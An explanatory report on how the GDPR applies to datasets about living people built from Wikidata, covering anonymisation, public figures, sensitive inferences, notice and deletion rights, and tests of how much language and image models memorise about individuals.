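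Random codes are better, but they do not help if the row also contains detailed facts. Deloitte could not look up an anonymous shareholder's comment on a public website, but someone with an unnamed row about a politician can identify her without a key to the code by matching her birth date and birthplace to Wikidata.

The ruling can help when the recipient gets no facts about the people. Suppose the university sends another institute a file that lists a random code for each person and the number of questions a model answered correctly about them. If the institute cannot get the key or reconstruct the scores, the file is probably anonymous for the institute. This works only if the institute uses the file for its own purposes. If it analyses the file on the university's behalf, the EDPB assesses the data from the point of view of the university, which has the key.

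It is also debatable whether the numbers in such a file relate to the people. Information relates to someone through its content, its purpose or its effect on them. A score of three out of five mainly describes the model, but a record of the model's false statements about a politician is also information about her.

### One row in three versions

The draft guidelines update a 2014 opinion on anonymisation. The EDPB took comments on them until 30 October 2026, so details may change. For the EDPB, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without finding their names.

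The guidelines set three criteria for anonymous data:

- **No Record Isolation:** No combination of values in the data belongs to just one person. McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* notes that this was previously called "No Singling Out".
- **No Linkage:** Nobody can join the records to other information in a way that would allow identification. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) points out that a probable match counts as well as a certain one.
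- **No Inference:** Nobody can use the data to deduce something about a particular person that could affect their rights or interests and that general knowledge would not reveal.

Data that meet all three are anonymous. Failing one does not settle the matter, but the holder then has to check whether the failure leads to an identifiable person. Three versions of a row about Merkel illustrate the test:

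| Version | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| With name | Angela Merkel, politician | Personal data |
| With Q-identifier only | Q567, politician | Personal data |
| With attributes only | Born 17 July 1954 in Hamburg, politician and physicist | Personal data |

The EDPB treats a dataset with names as an obvious case of personal data, so the named version needs no analysis. The EDPB treats codes that anyone can easily reverse the same way, and Q-identifiers are such codes.

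Removing the name clearly doesn't make an entry anonymous if the remaining attributes identify the person, as they do for Merkel. The same is true of a similar row for a less famous politician. The exact birth date probably makes the row unique in the file, so the row fails No Record Isolation. Joining it to Wikidata produces a name, so it also fails No Linkage. Anyone with the name can then find further facts, such as the politician's spouse or party, and connect any labels in the row to a real person.

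The EDPB cautions against relying on a lack of motivation to identify people, because motives are hard to prove and can change. It does not treat a contractual ban, such as a licence term, as equivalent to a ban in law, though such a clause can support technical measures. It also expects AI agents to keep reducing the time and cost of identification, which fits the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid.

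The maker could blur the row further, to "German politician born in the 1950s". This fits many people in Wikidata, and if the file contains hundreds of such rows, Merkel's is no longer unique. But the way the maker chose the people can undo this protection. If the maker states in a paper that the dataset covers the 1,000 most-viewed biographies, anyone can reconstruct the list from public page views. An attacker then has to find one person among 1,000 instead of 12 million, which takes about 10 bits of information instead of 23.5. Very few of the 1,000 will be German politicians born in the 1950s.

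If some rows in a file are identifiable and the holder does not treat them separately, the EDPB regards the whole file as personal data. A dataset of 950 actors who cannot be identified and 50 heads of government who can would therefore still fall under the GDPR. Its maker should also not call it "anonymous" or "de-identified", since under the draft, controllers should avoid such words while people remain identifiable.

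Given these results, an entity dataset about living people is unlikely to be anonymous. Statistics can be anonymous, such as the share of 1,000 actors whose birth dates a model gets wrong. Replacing names with codes does not make the data anonymous, but it may still reduce the risk to people.

### The attempt to narrow the definition

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have added a version of the SRB ruling to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not have been personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if someone else could. A new Article 41a would also have let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data stop being personal data for certain organisations.

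Supporters saw this as putting existing case law into the statute. Truth on the Market backed both changes, arguing that EU courts already judge identifiability from each organisation's point of view under *Breyer* and *EDPS v SRB*.

The proposal went further than those rulings by stating that information would not become personal data for an organisation merely because a later recipient might be able to identify the person. The EDPB, however, reads the case law to mean that if an organisation is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who can identify the people in them, the data are indirectly personal for the sender as well.

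The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed both changes. In a joint opinion quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they wrote that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". They also objected to letting the Commission decide what counts as personal data after pseudonymisation, because that decision determines where data-protection law applies.

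The member states largely agreed. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, dropped the new definition and Article 41a. EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, welcomed both removals in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later Council note kept both out, which a majority of delegations supported, and proposed a separate Article 29a on pseudonymisation for those who wanted the GDPR to cover the subject more fully. The Council's October position takes the same approach, according to White, though the European Parliament could still reopen the question.

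The outcome matters a great deal to a company that receives coded medical records and cannot trace the patients, but much less to the makers of entity datasets. Even under the Commission's wording, an organisation holding Merkel's Q-identifier, or her birth date and birthplace, could have identified her itself with a single search.

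## Who counts as a public figure, and which of their facts are public

A dataset entry can identify someone whether or not they are famous, but fame affects what others may do with the entry. Under the GDPR's balancing test, a prime minister has to tolerate more use of her personal data than her neighbour does. Many people in Wikidata have no public role, so they should not all be treated like the prime minister.

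### How people get into Wikidata

An item belongs in Wikidata if it meets any one of the three criteria listed in Wikidata's *Help:Items*:

- It has a page on a Wikimedia site, such as Wikipedia or the quotation collection Wikiquote.
- It is a clearly identifiable thing or person that editors can describe using serious, publicly available references.
- It fulfils a structural need, which usually means that other items become more useful by linking to it.

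Wikipedia's editors generally want substantial coverage in independent sources before they accept a biography. Wikidata's second criterion requires much less, and a person can meet the third regardless of their own importance. For example, if two sisters have entries, an editor may create one for their father so that both can link to him. English Wikipedia's roughly two million biographies cover only a minority of the people in Wikidata, though some of the others have an article in another language.

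Many researchers are in Wikidata because of their publications. About a third of all Wikidata items describe scholarly articles, according to *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges* (Bluerasberry, 2026), and editors link these items to entries for the articles' authors. One library programme recruited 50 universities to index their research in Wikidata. Bluerasberry, who declares a conflict of interest as a developer of these tools at the University of Virginia, says universities do this partly because it makes their work more visible to other internet services and AI. A chemist can therefore have a public profile of her papers, topics and co-authors even if nobody outside her field has heard of her.

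Wikidata's volunteers are reconsidering its notability policy, which dates from 2013, when the site was much smaller. Wikidata (2026) announced a discussion on reforming it in January, and a newsletter on Wikidata's *User talk:Legoktm* (2026) shows that a second round was under way in March. One question was whether to turn an essay on self-promotion into a policy. That change would not help people whom others had added to the site.

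### What the living-people policy asks of editors

Wikidata also has a policy on living people, under which information about them "deserves special consideration". *Ethical Considerations of Including Gender Information in Open Knowledge Platforms* (Lindsey, Kuriger Suiter and Hanselman, 2022) describes how the policy worked in 2020 and 2021. Much of it operates through warnings on individual properties. One warning marks a property as likely to be challenged, so editors know that a statement about a living person needs a good source. Another marks a property as one that may violate privacy. The properties "unmarried partner" and "medical condition" carry both warnings.

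Under the definition of the privacy warning, editors should generally leave out a statement about a living person that uses a property with this warning, unless the fact is "widespread public knowledge" or the person has openly supplied it. The definition is copied in *property that may violate privacy (Q56384)* on the portal of MaRDI, a German research-data project for mathematics. Software can read these warnings because a property called "living people protection class" links each marked property to the policy, as the MaRDI portal's *living people protection class (P57)* shows.

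Enforcement is weaker than the wording suggests. For instance, a date of birth on Wikidata is supposed to have a reference, but an editor can save the date without one, and a small warning flag then appears until somebody fixes it. Sources also disagree about whether the "sex or gender" property has a privacy warning. Lindsey and colleagues write that it does, while American Libraries, a magazine that reported on their research, wrote that it does not. Volunteers can change the warnings, so a dataset maker should check them on the day of the download.

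The policy also limits which past errors Wikidata may keep on record. Editors normally leave a disproved statement in place and rank it "deprecated", but Wikidata's *Help:Deprecation* requires them to remove, rather than deprecate, personal information that has no public source. A dataset maker who copies every statement regardless of rank will still pick up deprecated claims about living people, including false ones.

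Little-known people probably benefit least from this. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Resolution* on biographies of living people observes that articles about marginally known people are often neglected and improve slowly, if at all. That observation is about articles, but mistakes in rarely read Wikidata entries are also likely to last longer.

### How the Strasbourg court decides

The most developed European test for public figures comes from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU's Court of Justice. The Strasbourg court has relied on a 1998 resolution of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, which defines public figures as people who hold public office or use public resources and, more broadly, everyone with a role in public life, including in the arts and sport. That definition would cover almost any professional athlete, so the court also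 considers what someone has published about the person and why.

The European Court of Human Rights set out its criteria for balancing privacy against freedom of expression in two judgments on 7 February 2012. In one of them, *Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2)*, Princess Caroline of Monaco and her husband objected to a magazine photograph of them on a skiing holiday. The accompanying article discussed the illness of her father, the reigning prince, and how his family behaved during it. The court accepted that his illness was a matter of general interest and that the photograph had some connection to it, and held that Germany had not violated the couple's right to privacy by allowing publication.

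*Axel Springer AG v. Germany* concerned a television actor, known for playing a police superintendent, whom police arrested at the Munich beer festival for possessing cocaine. German courts stopped the newspaper *Bild* from reporting much of the story. The Strasbourg court held that this violated the newspaper's freedom of expression. The arrest took place in public, prosecutors had confirmed the facts, and the actor had sought attention by discussing his private life in interviews.

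Between them, the judgments tell national courts to consider:

- whether the publication contributes to a debate of general interest
- how well known the person is, and what the publication is about
- how the person has dealt with the media before
- how the publisher obtained the information, and whether it is true
- the content, form and consequences of the publication

Courts also consider the circumstances in which a photograph was taken and the severity of any penalty a court has imposed on the publisher. Someone who has cooperated with the press does not lose all protection.

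These criteria were written for journalism, but courts have also applied them in data-protection cases. In *Buivids* (2019), about a man who filmed inside a Latvian police station and put the video on YouTube, the EU's Court of Justice told the national court to take them into account. The Strasbourg court used them in its 2017 ruling on the Finnish tax data, noting that very few of the taxpayers were well known. The criteria fit a dataset imperfectly, because an article about a prince's illness can contribute to a debate by itself, while a row with his birth date contributes only through the research someone does with it.

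### A prime minister, a rower and a chemist

Suppose three living people have entries in Wikidata. The first is a serving prime minister. The second is a schoolteacher who came fifteenth in rowing at their only Olympics, twelve years ago. The third is a chemist whose entry exists only because she co-wrote some papers.

| What a court would consider | Prime minister | Rower | Chemist |
|---|---|---|---|
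| General interest | Her decisions, finances and fitness for office | His Olympic result | Her findings, if they matter outside her field |
| How well known | Throughout the country | Among rowing fans | Among chemists |
| Past dealings with the media | Campaigns and frequent interviews | A few interviews around the Games | None beyond her papers |
| Likely source of the facts | Official records and national press | Results lists and a local newspaper | Journals and a staff page |
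| Effect of one more copy | Small compared with existing scrutiny | Keeps an old episode attached to him | May spread details she never offered the public |

The prime minister's party, offices and age are plainly public. Her health is a harder case, because its relevance depends on her job. In *Éditions Plon v. France* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights considered a book by François Mitterrand's doctor, which revealed that the French president had hidden his cancer for years. The court accepted a temporary ban on the book just after Mitterrand's death, but not a continued ban nine months later, because by then the public interest in the history of his presidency outweighed confidentiality. A childhood operation has no such connection with the prime minister's office.

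A rower's event, team and result are public because he competed in front of spectators. Including his year of birth is reasonable in a sports dataset, because age helps explain performance. His marriage and present employer have nothing to do with the race, and his claim to be left alone gets stronger as the years pass. A doping ban would be of wider interest, though mainly in connection with his sporting career.

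The chemist has put her name on her papers, usually with her employer's, so a dataset of publications can include both. Publishing the papers did not make her birth date, citizenship or gender public. If she advised the government on a chemical spill, there would be a public interest in her advice but not in her family life. Having a Q-identifier does not make her a public figure for every purpose.

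A fame filter based on page views or the number of Wikipedia languages can help a dataset maker exclude the chemist and the rower, but it cannot show which of the prime minister's facts are connected to her public role. The maker therefore also has to justify each property.

### Spouses, parents and children

Editors can add a person's relatives to Wikidata without checking whether those relatives are famous. The properties "spouse", "father", "mother" and "child" link to other items, so a relative needs an item before an editor can fill in the link. The structural-need criterion can justify creating one. A later download of every item marked "instance of: human" includes the relative as a separate row, with no indication that the item exists only because of a family tie.

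Wikidata offers a less intrusive way to record children. According to Baker and Mahal, if a child is not notable enough for an entry, Wikidata records the birth only through the property "number of children". As historians, they criticise this because the number doesn't show when a woman had her children or how that affected her working life. The lack of detail is an advantage for a living child with no public role.

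In January 2022, OpenSanctions, which compiles lists of politicians and people under sanctions, described importing data from Wikidata for cabinet members and other senior officials in more than 150 countries and places, and for members of many national parliaments. It also deliberately collected data on their relatives and associates by following links from one person to the next. It called the results "surprisingly detailed in some cases", including those of Angela Merkel and Donald Trump.

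It cited guidance from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Banks must check customers who are politically exposed persons, meaning people with prominent public functions, because they have more opportunities to take bribes. The checks extend to relatives and close associates because a corrupt minister can put the money in a husband's or daughter's account, which a list of ministers alone would miss.

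Looking for hidden bribes is a good reason to include a minister's husband, but it also limits how far the family links should go. The EU's 2015 anti-money-laundering directive lists the spouse or partner, the children and their spouses or partners, and the parents as family members. An import that follows family links without a limit could also add a son-in-law's parents, who are not on that list. The reason also doesn't apply to other uses of the same data. A company measuring whether its chatbot remembers birth dates isn't looking for hidden bribes, so it cannot justify including the minister's daughter by pointing to OpenSanctions.

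An official's relatives can sometimes become newsworthy because of the official's position. In *Couderc and Hachette Filipacchi Associés v. France* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights protected a magazine's right to reveal that Prince Albert of Monaco had a son, reasoning that a reigning prince's child could matter to a hereditary monarchy. A rower's child, for example, has no comparable connection to public affairs.

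### When ordinary facts reveal sensitive ones

A spouse's name can also be special category data about both partners. The main authority is *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). Lithuania required the head of an environmental organisation that received public money to declare his private interests, and an ethics commission published such declarations online. The form asked for the name of his spouse, cohabitee or partner. The Court of Justice held that publishing that name could indirectly disclose sexual orientation, and that the GDPR's stricter rules for special category data cover sensitive information that someone can work out by comparison or deduction.

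In Wikidata, a person's sexual orientation can be inferred from three triples. Suppose one lists Maria as Anna's spouse, and the other two list Anna's and Maria's genders as female. Deleting the "sexual orientation" property from the dataset would not remove the information, because none of these triples uses it. Anyone can run the same comparison on every married couple in the dataset with a single query.

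Other properties can also be sensitive. Taking part in the Paralympics indicates a disability, so an athlete's list of competitions can be health data. Being a bishop reveals a person's religion, and trade union membership is itself a special category of data. An entity dataset can therefore contain much more sensitive data than its column headings suggest.

A woman's marriage to a man can also indicate her sexual orientation, so on a literal reading nearly every spouse column is special category data. The Court has not set a clear limit on how far this reasoning extends. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the controller was trying to find it out. A leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus would have limited the stricter rules to data that directly reveal such information,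 but the European Commission dropped the idea before publishing its proposal.

A dataset maker can at least distinguish large risks from small ones. If a man's marriage to another man is not widely known, publishing who his husband is could lead to him losing his job or put relatives abroad in danger. Publishing that a bishop is Christian carries little risk because it is already obvious. Both facts fall into the same legal category, but an exception also applies to the bishop's religion.

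### Facts people have made public themselves

A bishop who preaches in a cathedral has "manifestly made public" his religion, which lifts the GDPR's ban on processing it. A candidate who stands for a party has also made that part of her political opinions public. This exception covers most of the party memberships in a dataset of members of parliament. The controller still needs a legal basis for processing them.

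The GDPR exception covers only facts that the person made public. Wikidata accepts a privacy-sensitive statement if the person openly supplied it or if it is widespread public knowledge. If every newspaper in the country reports a leaked story about a minister's depression, editors can add the diagnosis to Wikidata without breaking its rule, but a dataset maker who copies it cannot use the exception. Dataset makers who use Wikidata therefore still need to check whether the person disclosed each sensitive fact.

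In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice narrowly interpreted the exception for data that people have manifestly made public. Germany's competition authority had barred Meta from combining users' Facebook accounts with data about their use of other websites unless they consented. The Court held that people who merely visit a dating site or a political party's website do not manifestly make anything public. Even clicking a "like" button counts only if they have explicitly chosen beforehand, for instance in their settings, to show the information to an unlimited number of people.

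In *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21, 2024), Max Schrems had mentioned his homosexuality at a panel discussion in Vienna that was open to the public and streamed online. The Court thought he might have manifestly made it public by doing so, and left the Austrian court to decide. But it held that the statement did not allow Meta to choose advertisements for him by processing other data about his sexual orientation from outside its platform, such as the websites he visited. It added that data minimisation prevents a platform from using all the personal data it holds for advertising without limits on time or type of data.

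By the same reasoning, a singer who announces her diagnosis on television does not make the rest of her medical history public. A dataset maker cannot add treatments that a tabloid reported or that software inferred from her cancelled concerts.

Criminal convictions fall under a separate rule, Article 10 of the GDPR, which allows their processing only under the control of official authority or where EU or national law authorises it with appropriate safeguards. The rule has no exception for facts that people made public themselves. A dataset column for Wikidata's "convicted of" property may therefore need a more specific legal justification than one for party membership, even if it covers only ministers whose trials were widely reported. National exemptions for journalism and academic expression may relax this rule.

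### How libraries record people's gender

To use the exception, a dataset maker needs to know whether a fact came from the person it describes. In May 2021, Lindsey and colleagues asked about this in a survey of how libraries, archives and museums handle gender, ethnicity, race and sexual orientation when they add living people to open knowledge projects. They advertised the survey on professional mailing lists, Twitter and a Facebook group for cataloguers, and kept it open for just under a month. Of 126 responses, they excluded 28 from people with no such project and 25 that were incomplete.

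That left 73 responses, 56 of them from the United States. Only 30 respondents said they were working on Wikidata, while 20 named Wikipedia and the rest used other projects, so the results cover more than Wikidata.

Respondents could tick more than one answer when the survey asked what their institution recorded about living people:

| Information recorded | Respondents who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 22 |
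| Ethnic group | 15 |
| Race | 12 |
| Sexual orientation | 4 |
| Other demographic information | 12 |
| None of this | 19 |

Lindsey and colleagues report the 22 as 26%, which is a share of the 84 ticks. The 22 are 30% of the 73 respondents, and would be a higher percentage of those who answered the question if some skipped it.

When asked where the information came from, 23 respondents ticked library authority files, which are catalogue records that standardise people's names, and 22 ticked "directly from the person being described". Institutional websites and other public websites got 19 ticks each, and social media got nine. Unlike a staff page, which may reflect what someone chose to say about herself, a catalogue record often reflects a cataloguer's decision.

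Of the 22 respondents who recorded sex or gender, 91% said they included references for the information they added, as did all four who recorded sexual orientation. A reference shows where an editor found a fact, but the source may be someone other than the person it describes. Of the 51 people who answered a question about policies, 12 had no policy and 19 had only an unwritten one.

Most of the 29 people who explained their aims wanted to make collections easier to search, for example by helping readers find books by women on a subject. Others wanted to draw attention to inequality. Both aims are sensible, and leaving out gender would make it harder to show that a collection neglects women. But of the 40 respondents who answered a question about using the data this way, only nine ran searches on these properties.

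Lindsey and colleagues warn that the same searches could help someone find and harass every transgender person at an institution. An entry can also reveal that a writer is transgender when she has never said so publicly. They conclude that it is safest to omit this information for living people, and that institutions that include it should ask the person whenever unsure.

The survey is small and five years old. People who worry about the ethics of cataloguing were probably more likely to answer it, so actual practice may be less careful than these figures suggest. Still, the figures show that a gender statement in an open knowledge base often comes from someone other than the person it describes.

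### Can a chosen property be incidental?

If no exception covers a sensitive fact, a dataset maker might argue that the fact was collected by accident. The EDPB allows a limited version of this argument in its draft scraping guidelines, based on *GC and Others*. In that case, four people asked Google to remove search results about them, including reports of a criminal conviction and of one man's role in the Church of Scientology. The Court of Justice held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine, but only once someone asks it to remove a result and it has to check the page.

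The Board requires that the collection be incidental and hard to prevent, and it also wants the developer's activity to resemble a search engine's in relevant ways. The draft defines incidental collection as processing that the controller does not intend but that happens to some extent despite measures to prevent it. Developers have stricter duties than search engines, which mainly have to respond to requests. A developer has to filter before collecting, delete sensitive data as soon as it finds them, and test whether anyone can extract them from the model. It must also delete data on request if the person gives a plausible indication that the data are sensitive.

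A maker who deliberately chooses a column such as "medical condition" cannot use the argument, but the draft leaves less obvious cases open. Suppose a maker selects "spouse" to test factual recall and has no interest in anyone's sexual orientation. After *OT*, it is still easy to foresee that the column will disclose sexual orientation, and the maker can detect this by comparing two gender columns. The argument would probably fail even if the collection counted as incidental, because the maker could have prevented it.

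Downloading every Wikidata property for 1,000 people is no better, even if the maker never thought about health or religion, because Wikidata labels its properties and anyone can read the list before downloading. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court held that a mixed set of data falls under the prohibition if it contains even one sensitive item and the controller collects everything together without being able to separate the items. Wikidata's columns are easy to separate, so the maker has even less excuse for keeping the sensitive ones.

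The argument is more plausible for free text. A maker who adds the opening paragraphs of 1,000 Wikipedia biographies may unintentionally include a sentence about an actor's stay in a clinic, even after filtering out medical and religious terms. But a hand-picked list of named people resembles a search engine's index less than a crawl of the whole web does, and someone could read all 1,000 passages.

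## Whether people can learn of the use, object and be removed

Under the GDPR, people can ask a dataset maker to show, correct or delete the data it holds about them, and can often object to its use. People who have never heard of the dataset cannot use these rights, so the GDPR requires the dataset maker to tell them about it.

### What a dataset maker has to tell people

Article 14 covers personal data obtained from a source other than the person, such as Wikidata. The controller must tell each person who it is, why and on what legal basis it is using the data, what kinds of data it holds, who will receive them and how long it will keep them. It must also name the source and explain the person's rights, including the right to complain to an authority.

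The controller has at most a month to inform people that it is using their data, or less if it discloses the data to someone else sooner. A university that downloads Wikidata entries on 1 March and publishes them in a dataset on 15 March therefore has two weeks.

A controller does not have to inform people individually if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Under the GDPR, this exception applies in particular to archiving, research and statistics, and the EDPB's draft scraping guidelines say that controllers processing data for other purposes should not routinely rely on it. To use the exception, a controller has to weigh the effort of informing people against how not knowing would affect them. It does this for the dataset as a whole, considering the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards.

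Even then, the controller must publish the information, for instance on its website. The EDPB recommends a searchable list of the pages scraped, with dates. This is hard for a company that has crawled much of the web, but the maker of an entity dataset could list the Q-identifiers and the download date.

### Between two of the Board's examples

The draft illustrates the exception with two cases. In Example 2, a developer collects posts from social media and forums going back 20 years and leaves out pages that directly identify people. A public notice is enough. In Example 3, a developer collects two years of discussions among 5,000 people in a closed group, with their names and email addresses, and has to inform each of them. A list of 1,000 living actors, athletes and musicians from Wikidata resembles both:

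| | Example 2 | 1,000 public figures | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Thousands or millions | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Direct identifiers | None | Names and Q-identifiers | Names, email addresses and participant IDs |
| Contact details | Developer may have none | Rarely in the data, often easy to find | In the data |
| Age of the data | Up to 20 years | Recent download, some old facts | Up to two years |
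| Individual notice | Not required | Debatable | Required |

The list is closer to Example 3 because it is small and names everyone, and many of the people on it have an agent or an official website. Writing to all 1,000 would take one person about four weeks, which is hardly disproportionate for a company that develops language models. The company should probably write to everyone whose contact details it can find easily, and rely on a public notice for the rest.

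A university has a stronger claim to the exception because it is doing research, but it still has to explain why it cannot email 1,000 people. This would be easy to explain for 100,000 people. The effect on people of not being told also matters. A prime minister loses little if nobody tells her that another dataset contains her birth date, but an athlete's husband may have no other way to find out that he is in the data.

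### Bisnode and the cost of postage

A Polish case about public registers shows that an authority may give little weight to the cost of notifying people. Bisnode, a business-information company now called Dun & Bradstreet, copied details of sole traders, company directors and others from official registers and sold reports based on them. It emailed the 682,439 people whose email addresses it had and put a notice on its website for everyone else.

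That left about 6.7 million people whom Bisnode had not contacted. It had postal addresses for nearly all of them and mobile numbers for the rest. It estimated that registered letters would cost more than 33.7 million zloty, almost as much as its 2018 revenue, and said the expense might force it to leave Poland.

Poland's data-protection authority, UODO, rejected this argument in *Decision ZSPR.421.3.2018* (2019). It said that the GDPR does not require registered post and that letters or phone calls would not be a disproportionate effort for a company that already had the contact details. UODO fined Bisnode about 943,000 zloty (roughly €220,000) and ordered it to inform the sole traders, including those who had closed their businesses. It treated the company's wish to save money as an aggravating factor.

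The decision also gives some idea of how many people act once they know. By September 2018, 12,630 people had used rights such as objection, correction or deletion. If they all learned of the data from Bisnode's emails, they were just under 2% of the people it informed. At the same rate, about 123,000 of the people Bisnode had not contacted would have used these rights if it had told them.

Bisnode appealed. According to IAPP's *Polish court overturns DPA's first GDPR fine*, a Warsaw court agreed with UODO in December 2019 that a website notice was not enough and that the cost did not excuse the company. But it upheld the order only for people who were still trading or had suspended their business. For former traders, whose current addresses Bisnode said it lacked, UODO first had to examine whether the company could lawfully keep such old data. The court also annulled the fine, because its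 size depended on how many people were affected.

The Supreme Administrative Court dismissed Bisnode's further appeal on 19 September 2023. UODO's *The Supreme Administrative Court upheld the decision* (2023) reports that the judges read the exception narrowly and thought it should generally apply to public purposes such as research or statistics. UODO then had to reconsider the fine and the order about former traders.

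Part of the case helps dataset makers. UODO accepted that informing company directors might take disproportionate effort, because the registers did not give their contact details and Bisnode would have had to search for them elsewhere. Wikidata entries rarely include a private address, so their subjects are more like the directors than the sole traders. But entries often link to the person's official website, in which case finding contact details would take little searching.

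### Correcting one copy among many

Someone who learns of a dataset can ask its maker for a copy of their data and have errors corrected. If the maker relies on legitimate interest or a public task, the person can also object. Unless the maker has compelling grounds to continue, it must then stop using the data and delete them if the person asks. The maker normally has a month to reply.

A research team may refuse to delete data if deletion would seriously impair the research. This is hard to argue when one person asks to be removed from a test set of 1,000 people, since removing one person changes a model's score by at most about 0.1 percentage points. The argument is more plausible if many people ask to be removed, especially if most of them belong to one group, such as politicians.

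Replacing names with codes can make these rights harder to use. If a controller no longer needs to identify the people in its data and cannot do so, the GDPR does not require it to collect extra information just to answer their requests, though those people can still provide identifying information themselves. The maker of a dataset with names or Q-identifiers cannot rely on this exemption, because it can find the row for any person in the dataset in seconds.

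Copies are a bigger problem. Suppose Wikidata gives an Olympic rower's year of birth as 1988 instead of 1989. A laboratory downloads his entry in March and publishes it in a dataset, which a company downloads in April. In May the rower notices the mistake and a Wikidata editor corrects it, but both copies still give 1988. If the company trains a model on its copy in June, the training data will include the wrong year.

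When the rower complains to the laboratory, it must correct its own file and pass the correction on to everyone it gave the data to, unless notifying them is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If anyone can download the file without registering, the laboratory does not know whom to notify. The company is a separate controller, so the rower can ask it directly, but he has probably never heard of it.

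Researchers have good reason to freeze a dataset, because they can compare two models fairly only on the same questions. They might also say that a file labelled "Wikidata, 1 March" accurately records what Wikidata contained that day, and the GDPR does judge accuracy in relation to the purpose of the data. But a test set uses each value as the correct answer, so a model that correctly says the rower was born in 1989 would lose a mark, which makes the error bad for the research as well as for the rower.

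Removing information is much simpler for a search engine than for a language model. According to figures Staufer cites, Google receives an average of 47,000 requests a month to remove links from search results for a person's name, and 84% come from private individuals. Google approves between 3.4% and 34.4% of requests in categories such as political or professional information, and between 48.2% and 96.8% in more sensitive ones, such as home addresses and sexual orientation. It grants a request by changing an entry in its index, but a language model has no such entry because what it learned about a person is spread across billions of numbers.

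### Measuring what a language model retains

People can hardly ask a company to delete a fact from a model unless someone can tell whether the model contains it. Staufer built WikiMem to check this. It has 5,650 sentence templates covering 243 properties, but the main experiment used only the five most common properties: occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship.

For each of the 200 people and each property, Staufer wrote one plain sentence, such as "Jane Doe's profession is biologist", and had language models produce and select ten paraphrases. Each of the 11 sentences had one version with the true value and 100 with false values taken from other people's entries.

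The test uses negative log-likelihood (NLL) to measure how improbable each sentence is under the model. NLL is the sum of −log p over every word or part of a word, where p is the probability the model gave it. A lower total means the model gave the sentence a higher probability.

A model may think "born in Paris" is likely for anyone with a French name, without knowing anything about the person. Staufer therefore compares the real name with jumbled versions of it, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". The score for a value v is:

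score(v) = average NLL with the jumbled names − NLL with the real name

The original formula also includes a generic subject, "This person", but at the setting used in the experiment that term cancels out.

Suppose the sentence with "biologist" has an NLL of 4 for Jane Doe and an average of 6 for the jumbled names. The score is 2, so the model rates the sentence as about e², or 7.4, times as likely with her real name. If "carpenter" has an NLL of 5 for Jane Doe and 5.5 for the jumbled names, its score is 0.5. The model passes the test for this sentence if "biologist" scores higher than all 100 false values. It would pass about 1% of the time by guessing.

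Staufer reports testing 15 models and gives rates for nine, all of which scored higher for well-known people than for lesser-known people. LLaMA 3.1-8B scored 38.8% for the well-known group and 22.4% for the lesser-known group. The much larger LLaMA 3.1-70B scored 18.7% for lesser-known people, so a larger model did not always score higher.

LLaMA 3.1-8B had memorised no facts about only three of the 100 lesser-known people, while Mistral-Small-24B had memorised none about 46. Mistral's developers may have filtered or deduplicated its training data. If so, the difference suggests that choices made before training can reduce what a model retains about individuals.

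### Why it matters how one counts

The percentages above use a strict count. A lenient count treats a fact as memorised if any of the 11 phrasings succeeds, and by that count LLaMA 3.1-8B had memorised more than 80% of the facts about well-known people.

Staufer describes the strict count in two ways that do not give the same result. One is the share of phrasings that succeed. The other is all-or-nothing, so that a fact does not count if a single phrasing fails. The difference is large for a fact that a model gets right only some of the time:

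| Phrasings that succeed | Share of phrasings | All-or-nothing | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 of 11 | 100% | Memorised | Memorised |
| 6 of 11 | 55% | Not memorised | Memorised |
| 1 of 11 | 9% | Not memorised | Memorised |
| 0 of 11 | 0% | Not memorised | Not memorised |

The choice of count matters legally because the GDPR's test is based on the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Asking a chatbot the same question in 11 ways takes a few minutes and costs almost nothing, so a fact that appears in only one answer is still easy to obtain. Staufer suggests that the lenient count may therefore be enough under the law. A company that reported only the strict count could make it seem that its model had lost most of the facts it can still produce.

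The lenient count also produces more false alarms. With 11 independent guesses, each with a 1 in 101 chance of being right, a model guessing at random would succeed at least once about 10% of the time. That is far below 80%, so luck cannot explain the result.

A more serious limitation is that the test includes the correct answer among the options the model ranks. A model can rank the correct birthplace, Leeds, above 100 others and still reply "London" when a user asks where the person was born. WikiMem therefore shows that a model associates a fact with a person, but not that a stranger could extract it.

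The sample is also narrow. Everyone in it has a Wikidata entry, all the sentences are in English, and none of the five properties covers health, family or convictions. Some false values are easier to rule out than others. The models tested are open models from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what the latest commercial chatbots have memorized about little-known people.

### Faces in image models

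A person who wants to know whether an image generator has learned their face might have to upload a photograph, which raises a privacy concern of its own. *NAMESAKES* tests a method that needs only the person's name.

The method relies on consistency, because an image model that has learned a face tends to draw it the same way each time. If the model has not learned a face for a name, it generates one that fits the name's apparent gender and ethnicity, and the results vary more. The researchers asked four models for four pictures of each of 1,269 public figures, and did the same for slightly altered names, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. Face recognition software then measured how much each name's four faces resembled each other, and whether they resembled the faces drawn for other names, which would suggest a generic face.

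To check the method, the researchers compared the generated faces with the people's Wikipedia portraits. For SDXL-Base, the test explained 58% of the variation in how closely the pictures resembled the real person, compared with 33% to 44% for the other three models. It also distinguished real names from altered ones 79% of the time with SDXL-Base, and 90% of the time for the more famous half of the sample.

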